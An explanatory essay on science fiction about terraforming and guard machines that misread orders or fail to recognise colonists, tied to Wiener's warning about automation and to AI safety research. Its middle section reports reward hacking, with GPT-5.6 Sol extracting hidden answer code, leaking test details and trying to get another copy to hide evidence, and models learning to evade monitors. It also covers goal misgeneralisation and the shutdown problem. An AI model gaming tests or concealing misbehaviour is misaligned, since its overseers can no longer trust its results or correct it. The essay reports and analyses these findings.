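The Doctor decides to blow up the city before more colonists arrive, then finds them already there, frozen in the ship he was about to destroy. They begin to wake, learn that the Vardy are killing people, and fetch guns. A boy whose mother is apparently among the dead starts to cry, two Emojibots seize him, and a colonist named Steadfast shoots. The Vardy register this as an attack on themselves and kill a man. The Doctor takes their self-defence as a sign that they are alive, and he resets them, so they forget the killings and that they belong to the colonists. He declares them the planet's native species, warns the colonists that they can't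 run the city themselves, and offers to negotiate, asking the Vardy whether they would like to charge rent.

In Tardis Wiki's account, the Doctor's diagnosis changes from scene to scene. He says that the Vardy's programming has become jumbled, that they are malfunctioning, and that they have begun to have ideas of their own, as slaves do. He also tells Steadfast that the Vardy want to help and that killing people is "just a side-effect". A reset would cure a malfunction, but if the trouble was the order to keep people happy, it would only take the colony back to the day before the old woman died, and the next death would start the killing again.

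The ending partly works because the reset apparently removes the order too. Machines that no longer serve the colonists have no reason to kill unhappy ones or to keep feeding and housing anybody, so the question about rent is partly serious.

The Doctor explains the reset with a fable about a fisherman who catches a magic haddock and gets three wishes. The fisherman wishes for his son to come home from a war and for a hundred gold pieces. His son's body arrives with a hundred gold pieces awarded for his service, and the fisherman uses his last wish to undo the first two. The fable closely resembles W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" (1902), in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation after machinery kills their son.

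### Wiener's argument

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, used Jacobs's story in his books as a warning about automation. He gave the warning its best-known form in "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", an article in *Science* in May 1960. One of his examples was a program by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, that had learned to beat Samuel at draughts. Wiener's argument, set out in steps, goes like this:

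1. A machine that learns can do things that its builders did not foresee.
2. Machines can act much faster than people can follow, so the action may be over before anyone has the information to step in.
3. Some actions cannot be undone.
4. People therefore can't count on correcting such a machine after they start it, and it will carry out whatever purpose they gave it at the beginning.
5. The purpose that people put into a machine may only resemble what they want. A machine that plays war games for points, for instance, could win on points at the cost of the nation's survival.
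6. So before they start it, they had better be sure that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

Samuel answered in *Science* a few months later. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are either its programmer's or derived from them by rules the programmer also supplied. He was right about the machines of 1960, but his reply does not refute the argument, because none of its steps requires a machine to have a will. A watchbird that stuns a surgeon has derived a subsidiary aim from its makers' definition, as Samuel described.

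Speed matters to Wiener in the second step only because it keeps people from intervening in time. Terraforming is slow, but in these stories other things prevent intervention just as well. The Gadmeer can't change their order because they exist only as stored records, and Sledge can't change his because he locked the controls himself. The Vardy do act fast once they start killing.

The conclusion is harder to apply than it sounds, because hardly anyone could list everything they care about. The stories depend on readers not thinking of funerals or surgery until the machine has gone wrong. An engineer who took Wiener seriously might do better to address the fourth step by building machines that people can still correct.

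### Would a clever machine misunderstand?

Readers often object that these plots need a machine to be both brilliant and stupid. To remake a planet, it must know chemistry, ecology and a good deal about what keeps people alive. Such a machine, they argue, would surely know that nobody who asked for happy colonists wanted it to kill a crying child, and so would not kill one.

The last step doesn't follow, because a machine can know what people want without having it as a goal. A tax lawyer who finds a loophole usually understands what the legislature intended, and that understanding helps her find it. Williamson's humanoids identify the people who object to their care and operate on them, so they know that people hate it. More intelligence would make them better at the surgery without changing their goal.

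The objection does count against some stories. In James P. Hogan's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979), a computer ordered to clear a ridge on the Moon quickly bombards it and nearly kills the people nearby. More common sense would have prevented that. The objection is weaker against "Smile", because a machine can know how to build walls and correct air without knowing what a funeral is for.

Designers could instead give the machine the goal of doing what people mean, so that it would behave better as it understood them better. This is probably the right direction, but somebody still has to define that goal correctly, including which people it refers to, and build it into the machine. An order to do what the Gadmeer meant might not have helped the Enkarans.

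### AI systems that exploit the letter of a task

Recent AI models offer a partial test, because they understand ordinary requests far better than any machine Wiener knew. Developers train many of them by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, an automatic check scores the result, and training strengthens whatever behavior scored well. If finding a hidden answer key scores as well as solving the problem, training strengthens that behavior too. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes a test of freelance jobs in which a model might fake a 3D rendering with an image generator.

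In June 2026 this behaviour spoiled a measurement. METR (2026), a research nonprofit, was testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find its *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than a hundred coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task disallows as cheating. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it slipped code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests.

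| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given; far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and the only difference between them is how the testers scored the cheating. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

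Unlike Sheckley's watchbirds, which obey their makers' words, GPT-5.6 Sol used methods that its written task ruled out. If its training is the cause, the badly specified order was the scoring used in training, and the written instructions came later and influenced the model less.

That makes the case more relevant to the readers' objection, because a model can break a written rule it is able to understand. METR also observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment, and describes the model as prone to "cheating and concealing misbehavior". Incidents that OpenAI reported to METR included attempts to tell another copy of the model to hide evidence. Concealment is hard to explain as a failure to understand what people wanted.

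Still, METR thinks that prompts and the exact phrasing of a task can affect how often a model cheats. Mantas Mazeika, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, told IT Brew that an instruction as simple as "Do your own work" can sometimes curb the cheating. So some of it may come from tasks that leave the rules unclear, as the objection would predict.

Later tests found large differences between models. Mazeika's group built CheatBench, which measures how often models take forbidden shortcuts. IT Brew reports rates of 78 per cent for xAI's Grok, 75 per cent for Google's Gemini and for DeepSeek, and 11 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the lowest. Gray Swan, an AI security company, tested for reward hacking in 25 scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists results from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.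 According to an Albanian news story, *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë*, the results were published on 1 December, and Gray Swan says it pays for the evaluations itself.

The two sets of figures can't be compared directly. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 11 per cent on CheatBench and 4.1 per cent in Gray Swan's test, presumably because the tasks and the definitions of cheating differ. But the spread of scores within each test suggests that a model can be capable without cheating heavily.

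A low rate is also harder to interpret than a high one. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it showed that OpenAI could detect it and was willing to report it. METR wrote that a future model with far fewer visible faults might be more worrying, since it could have learned to avoid detection. Mazeika told IT Brew that training can inadvertently teach models to evade their monitors when that is the most efficient way to earn the reward.

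## Machines that do not recognise the colonists

The robots in "Smile" recognised the colonists but had bad orders about them. In a recognition failure, the orders may be good. A rule such as "serve human beings" specifies what to do and whom to do it for, and the machine gets the second part wrong. A kinder rule wouldn't help the colonists, because the machine would apply it to somebody else.

The two faults can overlap. If the makers wrote too narrow a definition of a human being, that definition is arguably part of the order, and the order is bad. The distinction is clearer when the makers would have had no doubt that the colonists were the people they meant, but the machine fails to recognise them.

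### What the Winds were for

Karl Schroeder built *Ventus* around a disagreement of this kind. The planet's designers sent nanotechnology (machines too small to see) ahead of the settlers, to spread through the soil, the water and every living thing. The artificial intelligences that run the planet are called the Winds. Schroeder (2012) explains in *Alien Phenomenology, Object Oriented Ontology, and Ventus* that the machines in and on each object had to work out what the object was and then tell the settlers what it could do for them. The machines in flint would say it could start a fire, and those in mint would say it was edible.

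Nobody could have supplied a full list of labels for a planet that did not exist yet, so the system had to invent its own categories. Will Sargent, in an article that Schroeder quotes on his website, writes that as a grain of sand becomes part of a rock, and the rock a brick, the Winds tell one another what the thing now is. When they have no word for it, they coin one and share it. A person might talk to a single grain but could not talk to the desert, the joint intelligence of billions of grains. By the time the settlers landed, the Winds had spent centuries classifying a planet with no people on it.

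The Winds quickly classified the settlers as a kind of wildlife and their equipment as a disturbance. In Schroeder's account, the system "saw them, not as they wanted to be seen" but in its own terms, though to the settlers the machines seemed to have failed to recognise them. The Winds destroyed the equipment and fitted the people into the ecosystem. The novelist Jo Walton notes in her 2009 review for Reactor that they have done the same to every later landing.

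The Winds maintain the air and soil of Ventus, which are artificial and would turn poisonous again without constant upkeep. People who breathe, eat and die cause such a system little trouble, but a smelter does, so it is sensible for the Winds to treat them differently. During a siege in Schroeder's *Ventus*, a general named Armiger, who is really an agent of a hostile AI, has his gunners hurl burning sacks of pitch, oil and metal shavings over the walls into the enemy camp. The Winds ignore wood smoke, however large the fire, because it only returns carbon that trees had taken out of the air. Sulphur dioxide and hot metal look like industry to them. Because the Winds respond to the chemistry of the smoke, regardless of who lit the fire, Armiger expects them to arrive in a fury and flatten the enemy camp.

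In a smaller case in the first chapter, masons are repairing a wall when a "stone mother", one of the planet's mechanical life forms, flows over a workman's head like mercury and begins to suffocate him. Jordan Mason, a seventeen-year-old newly in charge of the crew, realises that the creature has mistaken the man's sweat for a leak and is trying to seal it. He soaks himself so that it will move to him, then jumps into a pond, where it lets go.

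### Thalience

The novel attributes all this to *thalience*, a word Schroeder derived from Thalia, whom the book calls the muse of Nature. The novel's fictional Hamburg Manifesto, in a passage that FoAM's *Thalience* reprints, defines it as an attempt to give nature a voice "without that voice being ours in disguise". A second definition, which Walton quotes, describes it from the machine's side, as a dream of no longer fearing that its every thought is "just the regurgitation of some human's thoughts". The Winds achieved thalience and, according to the introduction to a FactorDaily interview with Schroeder, lost the ability to communicate with people in the process.

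Schroeder has also used "thalience" for something less alarming, a possible successor to science. He imagines robots on the Moon that do physics experiments, copy themselves, share their findings and refine a theory. He assumes their theory would predict the same results as ours, but asks whether people could understand it if the robots had been free to invent their own concepts. Project Hieroglyph, a science-fiction project that lists him as a contributor, similarly describes thalience as engineered systems that generate their own categories for understanding the world.

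The physics question helps explain the Winds, because two descriptions of the world can make all the same predictions and still divide it into different categories. A Wind might accurately forecast how far a settler will walk in a day, what she will eat and when she will die, yet have no category for "the person I work for". More data about settlers would improve the forecasts but wouldn't necessarily add that category.

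Schroeder writes that *Ventus* wasn't really a cautionary tale about technology, and he told FactorDaily that fear of rampaging AI reflects "a pretty immature view of intelligence". He argues that an intelligence is always about something, and that only what it is about can be a threat. His example is the Mighty Brick, an AI in his later novel *Ashes of Candesce* (2012) that believes it is a particular brick lying on a floor and, however brilliant it may be, wants only to go on being a brick.

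That is a good reply to people who assume that any clever machine will want to conquer the world, but it is less reassuring when applied to *Ventus*. The Mighty Brick would be a nuisance only to somebody who needed to break it up. The Winds identify with the ecology of an entire planet, so almost anything the settlers might build gets in the Winds' way.

### Two parties among the Winds

By chapter 38 of *Ventus*, the Winds have split into two parties, Mediation and Thalience. Mediation includes the Winds that look after the ground and the climate, and it keeps some connection with the original programming. The swans, powerful Winds in orbit, fight for Thalience. Jordan has learned that Thalience thinks of humans as vermin.

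Mediation treats Jordan as an equal. It lets him read its library by closing his eyes, and gives him control of machinery that could raise a storm or turn back the winter. He can do this because Armiger secretly put implants in him. His companion Tamsin has none, and when she asks whether Mediation could cure her stiffness, Jordan explains that it heals only those who can talk to it. Tamsin is as human as he is, so even the friendly Winds are checking for a working connection rather than for a human being. Jordan reflects that people have starved for centuries in a landscape that would have given them anything they wanted if they had been able to ask.

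The simple test for a recognition failure gives a clear answer for Mediation, since the same machines with the same orders would look after Tamsin if they counted her. It is less useful for the swans, whose envoy knows that the colonists are people but doesn't think this obliges it to do anything for them. The envoy, a white creature part cat and part woman, orders a general named Lavin to march his army a thousand kilometres without a halt. When Lavin protests that his men will suffer, it replies, "That is not our concern." When he points out that they would all die, it understands the objection and arranges food and transport. The failure began as a misclassification but has become something close to rebellion. No Wind can refuse an order that protects the planet's basic ecology, but beyond that the Winds may do as they like, and Jordan understands that they could try to wipe out humanity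 if they found an ecologically safe way to do it.

Schroeder also gives reasons to be wary of the old arrangement. Mediation sends Jordan and Tamsin an escort of hundreds of animals, with predators and prey walking side by side, and Tamsin weeps at its beauty. The next day a bear tears out the throat of the gazelle beside it, because the bear has to eat, and the rest of the herd walks calmly around the body. Tamsin calls this evil. Jordan wonders whether the designers meant people to treat every living thing on the planet as a puppet, as the settlers could have done if the machines had recognised them as masters. If so, he says, he can see Thalience's point.

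### Lost keys

The other stories in this group are less philosophical. In Walter M. Miller Jr.'s "I Made You" (1954), an armed machine called Grumbler guards a stretch of the Moon after a war. The story has no colonists or terraforming, but the man Grumbler hunts is as stranded as a colonist would be. Schlock Value's *I Made You* (2018) recounts the plot in full. The part of Grumbler that tells friends from enemies has failed, so it treats everything that moves as an enemy. When a team comes to repair it, Grumbler kills everyone except Sawyer, the man who programmed it, who hides in a cave with a dwindling supply of oxygen.

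Sawyer is also the person best placed to defeat Grumbler. The machine runs on sunlight and the two-week lunar night has begun, so he radios an approaching rescue party to destroy the spare power supplies scattered around its territory. This would starve it of power, but not before his own air ran out. Grumbler picks up the message. It has also extended the range of its main weapon beyond the figure in the manual, which the rescuers are relying on, and it kills them from miles away. Sawyer comes out of the cave, shouts the words of the title, and dies.

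"I Made You" belongs partly with the stories of breakdown, since one good repair would end the danger. This breakdown is worse than others because the fault is in Grumbler's ability to recognise people. Somebody has to get close to repair it, and it lets only people it recognises get close. Sawyer shouts truthfully that he made Grumbler, but this doesn't help him. A guard machine can check a signal, much as the claws in Dick's "Second Variety" check for soldiers' identity tags, but it can't check who made it.

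Armies have had real accidents of this type. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and its operators had about a minute to question that classification. The British inquiry concluded that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably stopped working.

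In Tsutomu Nihei's manga *BLAME!* (1997–2003), the security system still works, but humans have lost the gene it uses to identify authorised people. Humans once controlled the City, an artificial structure that has long since outgrown the Earth, through a network that only people with the gene had the right to use. An infection long ago removed the gene from the population. The security system, called the Safeguard, exists to keep unauthorised people away from the network, and it now kills people who lack the gene, which is practically everyone. Machines called Builders keep extending the City, with nobody to tell them when to stop. The hero, Killy, wanders through the City searching for somebody who still carries the gene.

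Nihei's City is related to the terraforming story but isn't an example of it, because it covers worlds over and doesn't prepare them for anybody. Its security design is uncomfortably plausible, though. A gene makes an attractive key because it is hard to steal or forget, but only a person with the gene could order the system to accept people without it. Nobody kept another way in, perhaps because an intruder would look for that first.

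### Robots that have stopped believing in people

Sci Phi Journal's *The Unbelievers* (2017) is a short, rather funny story about actual terraforming robots. Humans landed them on a planet five hundred years earlier, along with a Seedship that sent them power and program updates on the same beam. When three officers arrive ahead of the colonists, an enormously fat android, T-370156, politely tells them that humans are an old superstition and that robots evolved, as anyone can see from how badly designed they are.

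The officers gradually work out that the robots blew up the Seedship, losing both their power and their link with humans. The robots then fitted themselves with chemical converters, which can turn almost any raw material into energy and make the android bulky. The converters are terribly inefficient. The robots used up the island's petroleum, fought the "Gas Wars" over fuel, and left the island in a worse state than if nobody had tried to terraform it. They no longer have receivers, so humans can only communicate with them by speaking aloud.

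Commander Zuniga cuts his palm to show that he bleeds. The android, looking bored, cuts its own and drips green coolant. When Zuniga asks what proof it would accept, it thinks for a moment and concludes that no proof is possible. Other androids have often claimed to be human to get themselves obeyed, and a sufficiently advanced one could have rebuilt itself in flesh. Zuniga then offers a miracle, something only a human could do, and the android answers that a miracle would only be something robots hadn't understood yet.

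The android's reasoning is better than it sounds. Evidence supports a claim only if it would be less likely were the claim false, so if impostors can bleed just as well as humans, bleeding is not evidence that someone is human. But the android wrongly assumes that a perfect impostor could always exist, and so gives every possible observation zero weight. The robots fail to recognise the colonists because they no longer believe there is anybody to recognise, not because someone has tampered with the recogniser or a key has gone missing.

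This is also the only story in the group in which the colonists become the greater danger. The robots will eventually have to fight one another again or spread to other land, and Zuniga considers razing the island from orbit, which his engineer calls mass murder. The alternative is to confine the robots to the island and sink anything that tries to leave.

### Where to set the pass mark

The android has been fooled, or fears being fooled, so it lets nobody in. Any system that checks identity faces a milder form of the same choice. It can make a *false rejection*, which locks out somebody who belongs, or a *false acceptance*, which admits somebody who doesn't. In an invented example, 1,000 real colonists and 100 impostors arrive at a colony's gate, and the machine scores each of them out of ten for resemblance to its records of human beings.

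| Pass mark | Colonists locked out on arrival | Impostors admitted | Colonists locked out 200 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 400 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 7 | 100 | 10 | 400 |
| 5 | 10 | 40 | 100 |

No pass mark eliminates both errors, because some colonists match the records less closely than the best impostors do. The right choice depends on how much harm each error does. If admitting one impostor does as much harm as locking out ten colonists, the three marks are equivalent to locking out 410, 200 and 410 colonists, and the designer should choose 7.

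The last column shows the results if, after two centuries, changes in genes, implants or speech have lowered each descendant's score by two points, while the impostors' scores have stayed the same. The strictest gate now admits none of the descendants, which is the situation in *BLAME!*. The cost of a pass mark of 7 has risen from 200 to 500, and a mark of 5 is now no worse. If a machine never updates its records, it becomes stricter in effect every year, even though nobody has altered it. Updating them means learning from the people it admits, so an impostor who gets in can teach it to accept others.

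A customer whose bank rejects her password can telephone the bank, but a colonist whom a machine rejects in these stories has nobody to call and may die. A designer could use two tests, a strict one for whose orders the machine obeys and a very loose one for whom it must avoid hurting. An impostor who passed only the second would be safe from the machine but couldn't command it. This looks like an easy precaution for a terraforming machine. It would be much harder to add to Grumbler, because sparing intruders defeats the purpose of a guard. That may be one reason why the weapons in these stories are so much more lethal to their owners than the diggers are.

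### Learned categories

The Winds had to be free to make up categories, which went badly, but fixed categories can also fail. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software labelled her a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle by turns, and each time the label changed, it stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and its designers had made no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, as she was. The safety driver, whose job was to take over, had been looking at a phone.

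Modern systems learn much of how they classify things through training, without anyone writing it down. This can lead to a fault that AI researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a trained system keeps its skill in new conditions but pursues the wrong aim. In the classic demonstration, described in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a program to run and jump through thousands of levels of a simple video game called CoinRun. They rewarded it for reaching a coin that always lay at the far right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the program still dodged the obstacles expertly, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

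The reward was correct, so this differs from the reward hacking in the previous section. But "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" had earned the same score in every training level, so nothing in training favoured the goal the researchers intended. When they moved the coin in even a few per cent of the training levels, the program missed it much less often.

A terraforming machine could learn to recognise people in the same way. It might train at a site where the air is unbreathable and everybody wears an orange pressure suit. It could pass every test of whether it steers around people, having learned only to steer around orange. When its work made the air breathable, the colonists would take off their suits, and the machine would no longer steer around any of them.

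A looser version of the problem occurs in language models. Betley and colleagues first circulated their finding in 2025, and *Nature* published it in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the answers contained security holes and did not mention them. The model then gave harmful replies to questions unrelated to code, about a fifth of the time on a selected set. The effect largely disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer-security class. The code was just as bad, so the model had evidently learned something about how to treat the person asking. Unlike in CoinRun, the training examples themselves were harmful, but in both cases the system learned something broader than, or different from, the task it was trained on.

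One proposed remedy applies directly to colonists who arrive late. Ordinary training raises a program's average score. If the coin is out of place in only one level in a thousand, a program that always ignores it loses just a tenth of one per cent, so ordinary training does little to correct the error. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues instead used *regret*, the gap between the best possible score in a level and the score the program gets. That gap is as large as it can be in the level with the misplaced coin, so a training method that selects the levels with the most regret will keep returning to that one until the program learns to go for the coin. They proved that a program which keeps its worst regret close to the minimum can't misgeneralise in this way, within their formal definition. In small maze-like games,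 training methods based on regret did better than ordinary training, though they did not always find the ideal solution.

The trainer can only choose among levels that someone has enabled it to generate. For the Winds, the odd level was the day the settlers landed, after centuries without a landing. To prepare them, a designer would have had to include that day in the training, with settlers who differed from the ones the designer expected.

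## Machines that repair, copy and change themselves

Designers can train and test a terraforming machine only before launch. In many stories it then spends centuries repairing and copying itself, so the machine that meets the colonists may differ a good deal from the one they tested. Self-repair, self-copying and evolution are separate abilities, and a machine with one doesn't automatically gain the next, though writers often treat all three as a single process.

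*Self-repair* returns a machine to an earlier condition, and *replication* produces another machine like it. *Heritable change*, the only one of the three that produces drift, is an alteration that later copies or repairs preserve, whether it began as an accident or a deliberate improvement.

Suppose a digger wears out a gear every year. If it cuts each new gear from a stored drawing, the thousandth will match the first. It could also build a thousand complete diggers from stored drawings, and the last would be as good as the first. But if it measures each worn gear and cuts the new one to that size, it passes on the wear. If each gear loses a hundredth of a millimetre in use, the gears will be a centimetre smaller after a thousand years, and the digger will have drifted without ever replicating.

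*Rise of the Self-Replicators* (Taylor and Dorin, 2020) traces the history of these ideas. In the chapter *The Next Evolution*, Taylor and Dorin similarly distinguish "standard-replicators", which make faithful copies, from "evo-replicators", which can evolve. They call a replicator that can also manufacture other things a "maker-replicator", and note that many people working on maker-replicators try to prevent evolution.

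### Von Neumann's scheme

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out in the late 1940s how a machine could copy itself. An old objection held that this was impossible because the machine would need a complete description of itself. Since the description is part of the machine, it would have to include a description of the description, and so on forever.

Von Neumann avoided this by using the description in two different ways. His machine has four parts: a *constructor*, which builds whatever a description specifies; a *copier*, which duplicates a description without acting on it; a *controller*, which runs the other two; and a *description* of the constructor, copier and controller. It replicates like this:

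1. The controller feeds the description to the constructor, which builds a new constructor, copier and controller. The new machine has no description yet.
2. The controller feeds the same description to the copier, which duplicates it.
3. The controller puts the duplicate into the new machine.
4. The controller switches the new machine on. It now has all four parts and can start again at step 1.

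The description does not need to include a description of itself, because the copier duplicates it without interpreting it, as a photocopier duplicates a page. Living cells do much the same thing when they use their genes to build proteins and copy those genes by a separate process.

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) recounts the informal version, in which the machine sits in a "sea" of spare parts. It picks out a part, checks it against its instructions and throws it back if it is the wrong one. Von Neumann later developed a mathematical version on a grid of squares, each in one of 29 states.

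The scheme also determines which changes a machine passes on. The constructor builds the offspring from the description, and the copier duplicates the description along with any errors in it, so the offspring inherits those errors but not physical damage to the parent, such as a dented arm. If an error damages the constructor, copier or controller, the offspring usually can't reproduce, so the error isn't passed on again. But the description may also cover equipment that plays no part in copying, and von Neumann saw that an error there can be passed on indefinitely.

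Colonists need a terraforming machine's air plant and the software that recognises people, but the machine can copy itself without either. A line of replicators could therefore lose both and go on multiplying, much as cave fish have lost their eyes.

Other ways of copying are riskier. In the 1970s Richard Laing showed that a machine could reproduce without a stored description, by inspecting its own structure and building a copy of what it found. Such a machine, like the digger that measures its worn gear, could reproduce its own damage. Taylor and Dorin report that several researchers have questioned how reliable this method would be.

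### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education brought researchers to the University of Santa Clara in California for ten weeks. One team designed a factory for the Moon that could build copies of itself. Freitas and Gilbreath edited the report, which mentions terraforming only in passing, as something people might attempt with such machines.

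The factory would start from a "seed" of 100 tonnes, roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed. Five paving robots would melt lunar soil into basalt slabs with focused sunlight. Mining robots would dig a ring-shaped pit around the site, and a chemical plant, workshops and assembly robots would turn the soil into parts and then machines, all under a canopy of solar cells. The whole seed would be 120 metres across. The team assumed that the seed could make its own weight in machinery every year, and estimated that describing it would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes. The team called its figures "only crude estimates".

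A 100-tonne factory that doubles its mass every year weighs 100 × 2ⁿ tonnes after *n* years, or 102,400 tonnes after ten. Freitas and Gilbreath's growth table reaches 1,024 units, with an output of 102,400 tonnes a year, in the eleventh working year rather than the tenth, because unpacking the seed takes the first year. Each working year in the table equals two calendar years, presumably because the factory runs on sunlight and the Moon is dark half the time, so the total is 22 calendar years.

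According to the report, about three billion seeds would cover the entire Moon, which would take between 32 and 33 working years at the same rate. One working year before the end, half the Moon would still be bare. In practice, growth would probably slow sooner, since a factory surrounded by others has no room to build a copy, although the team thought that good transport between units could ease the crowding.

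Making all of its own parts is harder for a factory than growing. Engineers call a system *closed* if it can produce everything it is made of. Earlier studies of space manufacturing had put closure at 90 to 96 per cent, with Earth supplying the rest as "vitamin parts" such as microchips and ball bearings. The team calculated that a factory could reach 90 per cent by processing between 2 and 14 kilograms of lunar soil for each kilogram of machinery. Full closure would take 45 kilograms of soil for the team's design, which uses 18 elements, and nearly 3,000 for a factory that used the same mix of 84 elements as American industry.

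That missing few per cent would also be a simple means of control, because a replicator that can't make ball bearings can't multiply beyond the supply of them. Few stories explain where replicators get parts such as microchips, and fictional replicators almost never have this weakness.

The team also suggested other ways to limit the number of factories. In one plan, each factory builds three replicas and then switches permanently to making useful goods, which leaves 40 factories after three generations. The instructions could contain a "cutoff command after a predetermined number of replicas", with each generation marking one off. People on Earth could also send a signal that would "easily cut the power of the main bus". This should work because a factory gets its power from one central system, unlike an animal, whose cells each make their own energy.

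The team worried more about smaller machines, weighing between 100 kilograms and 10 tonnes, because once they started copying themselves "their multiplication may be difficult to stop". It suggested designing them to lose the ability to copy themselves when crowded, or building predator machines to hunt them.

The team also asked how simple a machine could be and still find and get around an off switch inside itself. This question is an early form of what AI researchers now call the *shutdown problem*. The team concluded that the machine would need at least four abilities: to form new concepts, inspect itself, write its own programs and rebuild its own hardware. A machine that can make major repairs to itself already has some ability to inspect and rebuild itself.

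### How quickly copies go wrong

If a machine's description is a billion bits long and its copier gets one bit in ten billion wrong, each copy contains 0.1 errors on average and has about a 90.5 per cent chance (*e*^−0.1) of containing none. The chance that 20 copies in a row are all perfect is 0.905^20, or about 13.5 per cent. After 20 generations, roughly six lines of descent in seven therefore contain at least one copying error.

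A simple way to correct errors is to keep three copies of the description and, for each bit, use the value that at least two copies share. The result is wrong only if two copies have an error in the same place. If each copy has an error in one of every ten billion bits, that happens about three times in 10²⁰ bits.

| Length of description | Method | Average errors per copy | Lines altered after 20 copies |
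|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion bits | Single copy | 0.1 | 86.5% |
| 1 billion bits | Vote of three | 0.00000000003 | About 1 in 1.7 billion |
| 272 billion bits (NASA's seed) | Single copy | 27 | Practically all |
| 272 billion bits (NASA's seed) | Vote of three | 0.000000008 | About 1 in 6 million |

NASA's factory would never produce a perfect copy without error correction, which requires two extra copies of a 34-gigabyte file and almost eliminates drift through copying errors. A writer whose replicators mutate within a few centuries therefore has to explain why nobody took this precaution, or why it failed.

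Voting could fail if a faulty copier damaged the same place in all three copies. The calculation assumes that errors occur in each copy independently. Voting also preserves whatever the description contains, so it does not stop a machine from redesigning itself on purpose.

Precautions of this kind matter more when there are many machines. Suppose the NASA team's cutoff command allows 30 doublings and takes up 100 bits, and that an error in any of them disables it. If each machine stores the command only once, suppose this happens in one of every 100 million machines built. Thirty doublings produce about a billion machines, so about ten will have a broken cutoff and keep doubling after the others stop. With a majority vote among three stored copies, the expected number of broken cutoffs falls from ten to about three billionths.

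### Five stories

Dick's "Second Variety" and "Autofac" are the best-known early stories about machines that make more machines. Stanisław Lem's *The Invincible* (1964) and Hogan's *Code of the Lifemaker* (1983) are about machines that have evolved on their own for a very long time. Alastair Reynolds's "greenfly", which appear in "Galactic North" (1999) and *Absolution Gap* (2003), are self-replicating terraforming machines that have escaped control. The five kinds of machine differ in what they copy, what varies between copies and what determines which variants spread.

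| Work | Copying | Variation | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Second Variety" | Factories build weapons from their own designs | The factories invent new models | Apparently the factories, which build what gets into enemy bunkers |
| "Autofac" | Factories send out seeds that grow into small factories | Only size, as far as Dick shows | None yet |
| *The Invincible* | Small flying machines make more of their kind | Body size, energy needs and behaviour in groups | Millions of years of conflict over energy and materials |
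| *Code of the Lifemaker* | Factories and robots copy damaged programs | Errors, and later the mixing of programs from two parents | Competition for parts and power |
| Greenfly | The machines copy themselves and their plan for habitats | None that the plot needs | None that the plot needs |

"Second Variety" takes place near the end of a war between Soviet and United Nations forces. The UN has released "claws", bladed robots built in automatic underground factories. Major Hendricks sets out for the enemy lines to discuss peace, and a boy with a teddy bear follows him. The enemy soldiers shoot the boy, who turns out to be a machine, like the wounded soldiers who beg to be let into bunkers. The survivors know about the first and third varieties from number plates on the wrecks, and they try to work out who among them is the second. Hendricks gives the only escape rocket to a woman named Tasso,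 then sees several identical Tassos walking towards him. He realises that the bomb she used against another variety was made for that purpose, so the machines are already arming against one another.

The factories in the story hold the claws' designs and change them deliberately, so the machines go from rolling blades to convincing imitations of people in only a few years. The claws themselves do not reproduce, and evolution by accidental errors could not have worked nearly so fast. The film version, *Screamers* (1995), moves the war to a mining colony on another planet, which brings it closer to the stories about colonists.

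The factories in "Autofac" have kept delivering consumer goods since a war five years earlier and are using up the resources that people need to start again. A group of survivors tries to stop them. When they wreck a delivery, the truck radios for an identical one. When they write on a complaint form that the milk is "thoroughly pizzled", the network sends a robot to collect information, but the robot can't understand that nobody wants the goods. Finally they trick neighbouring factories into fighting over a scarce material. In the ruins of one factory they find a hidden level still working, shooting out metal seeds that will grow into tiny factories.

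The factories in this story still do what they did on the first day, and as they replicate they spread an order that nobody can cancel. Perfect copying would make the survivors' position worse, because no seed could lose the order through a copying error.

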